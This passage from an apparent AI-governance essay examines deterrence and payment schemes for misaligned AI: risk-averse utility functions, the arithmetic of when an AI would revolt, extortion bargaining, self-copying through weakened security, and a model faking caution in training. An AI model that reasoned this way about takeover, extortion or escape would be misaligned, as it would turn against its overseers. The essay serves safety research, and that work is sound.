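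In these models, humanity could also avoid extinction and still keep far less than 99% of the future. An AI that takes 40 every year may have all the real power, and Thompson accepts that his argument covers enslavement. He thinks the AI would have a reason to keep its slaves healthy and educated if this made them more productive.

### Paying AIs that dislike risk

An AI that values each unit of resources equally is very hard to buy off. If it thinks it has an even chance of taking over the universe, humans would have to offer it more than half the universe not to try. *Risk-Averse AIs* therefore proposes training AIs to prefer a small, reliable payment to a gamble on an enormous prize.

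The suggested utility function is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth and α measures its aversion to risk. Utility rises quickly at first and never exceeds 1, so beyond a certain point more wealth makes almost no difference. Suppose α is 0.01 per dollar, the AI has a 50% chance of taking over, and it thinks there is only a 51% chance that humans will pay what they promise. An offer of $394 is enough to keep the peace. Spread over time, this is about 10 cents a day.

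If α were 10,000 times smaller, the AI would want about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day. That could still be a good price for a superintelligence's work. But an AI that was too risk-averse might steal $10 that it was almost sure to get instead of working for a larger but less certain payment.

This kind of risk aversion would also greatly reduce what an AI could gain from extortion. Suppose the AI with α at 0.01 could destroy a world worth $100 trillion, and humans valued each extra dollar as much as the last. Under Nash's bargaining rule, the AI would get only about $2,800, compared with $50 trillion if it valued dollars the way humans did.

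No payment will deter an AI that is more confident of taking over than of being paid. If it thinks a revolt is 90% likely to succeed and humans are 80% likely to keep their word, it will revolt whatever they offer. *Risk-Averse AIs* accepts that very powerful AIs may be in this position. It proposes making deals with weaker AIs first, in the hope of using their work to align the more powerful ones that come later.

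Other proposals for deals with misaligned AI have a similar aim, including those by Stastny and colleagues and by Lukas Finnveden, which *Risk-Averse AIs* cites. Humans might pay an AI to admit that it is misaligned, or to find security flaws and watch other AIs. An admission would be especially useful for deterrence, because humans could learn what the AI wanted from how it spent the payment.

The AI would also have to trust the offer, but developers control nearly everything it sees and have often made AIs fake offers. Possible remedies include a communication channel that developers never use for fake offers, public records of past payments, and a charitable trust with a legal duty to meet AIs' reasonable requests. Small payments also help, because an AI can see that humans could easily afford them.

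The main uncertainty is whether training an AI to be risk-averse would work when the stakes were real. *Risk-Averse AIs* reports that in early experiments, language models trained on small gambles were also substantially, though imperfectly, risk-averse about enormous ones. That is encouraging, but no experiment can safely offer a model a genuine chance to take over the world. A misaligned AI might also choose the cautious answers during training because it was waiting for such a chance.

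### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for deterrence in AI concerns threats between states. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence alone, because the rival might lose control of the AI or use it to dominate other states. States would therefore sabotage dangerous projects, and the threat of sabotage would discourage anyone from racing ahead. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and says it already describes the situation between the leading powers.

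Sabotage could begin with spying and hidden interference, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres or power plants. Data centres are hard to protect. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the argument into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives about a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay the American project by at least six months through sabotage, and if it did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that the argument is right.

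Critics cited by Delaney argue that no single event shows when a project has become too dangerous. The United States could expand its computing power gradually, without ever giving China an obvious moment to act. China might also fear a wider war, or the United States might think China was bluffing. Delaney replies that an unclear limit can still deter, and that a series of small attacks would show how serious China was.

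This threat is aimed at governments rather than at an AI itself. If it works, it is because governments want to survive and their data centres stay in one place. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves say that it requires rational actors. It could help prevent an unaligned AI from being built, or destroy one that had not yet spread. Once copies were running elsewhere, bombing the original data centre would not stop them.

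The proposal could even make escape easier. Delaney suggests that supporters of mutual sabotage might not want the strongest computer security, so that rivals can watch each other's projects and disrupt them without bombing them. An unaligned AI could use the same weaknesses to copy itself to outside computers.

### Who would suffer from retaliation

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack on them would kill fewer people. This would also make it easier for humans to strike an unaligned AI, but it would not protect people who relied on the data centre for medical care or food deliveries. The more useful an AI made itself, the more humans would lose by punishing it, and the less it would believe their threats.

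Separate backup systems would help solve this problem. If backups meant that humans lost only 4 by shutting down the AI, instead of the 20 in the earlier example, they could justify a shutdown even in response to a theft of 5.

Nobody knows whether future AIs will be able to suffer, but if they can, threatening them also raises a moral question. *Risk-Averse AIs* treats this possibility as a reason to pay AIs more than the minimum. It is also a strong reason not to threaten them with something worse than deletion, even though that might be the only punishment that could deter an AI with nothing to lose. Because AIs are software, humans who carried out such a threat could inflict the same suffering on thousands of copies, including copies that took no part in the attack. Moorhouse and MacAskill feared that threats, if carried out, could destroy much of the value of the future, and in this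 case humans would be making them.

Humans would also encourage the AI to reply in kind, and would probably have more to fear from such an exchange. An AI could be sure that people suffer, but people might not know whether the AI does.

A less cruel way to deter an AI that expects deletion is for humans to promise to store its weights if it cooperates, and perhaps to run it again when that is safe. Storage costs very little, which makes the promise easier to believe. If the AI valued a successful revolt at 100, the promise at 10 and deletion at 0, and expected deletion only after a failed revolt, it would revolt only if its chance of success was above 10%.
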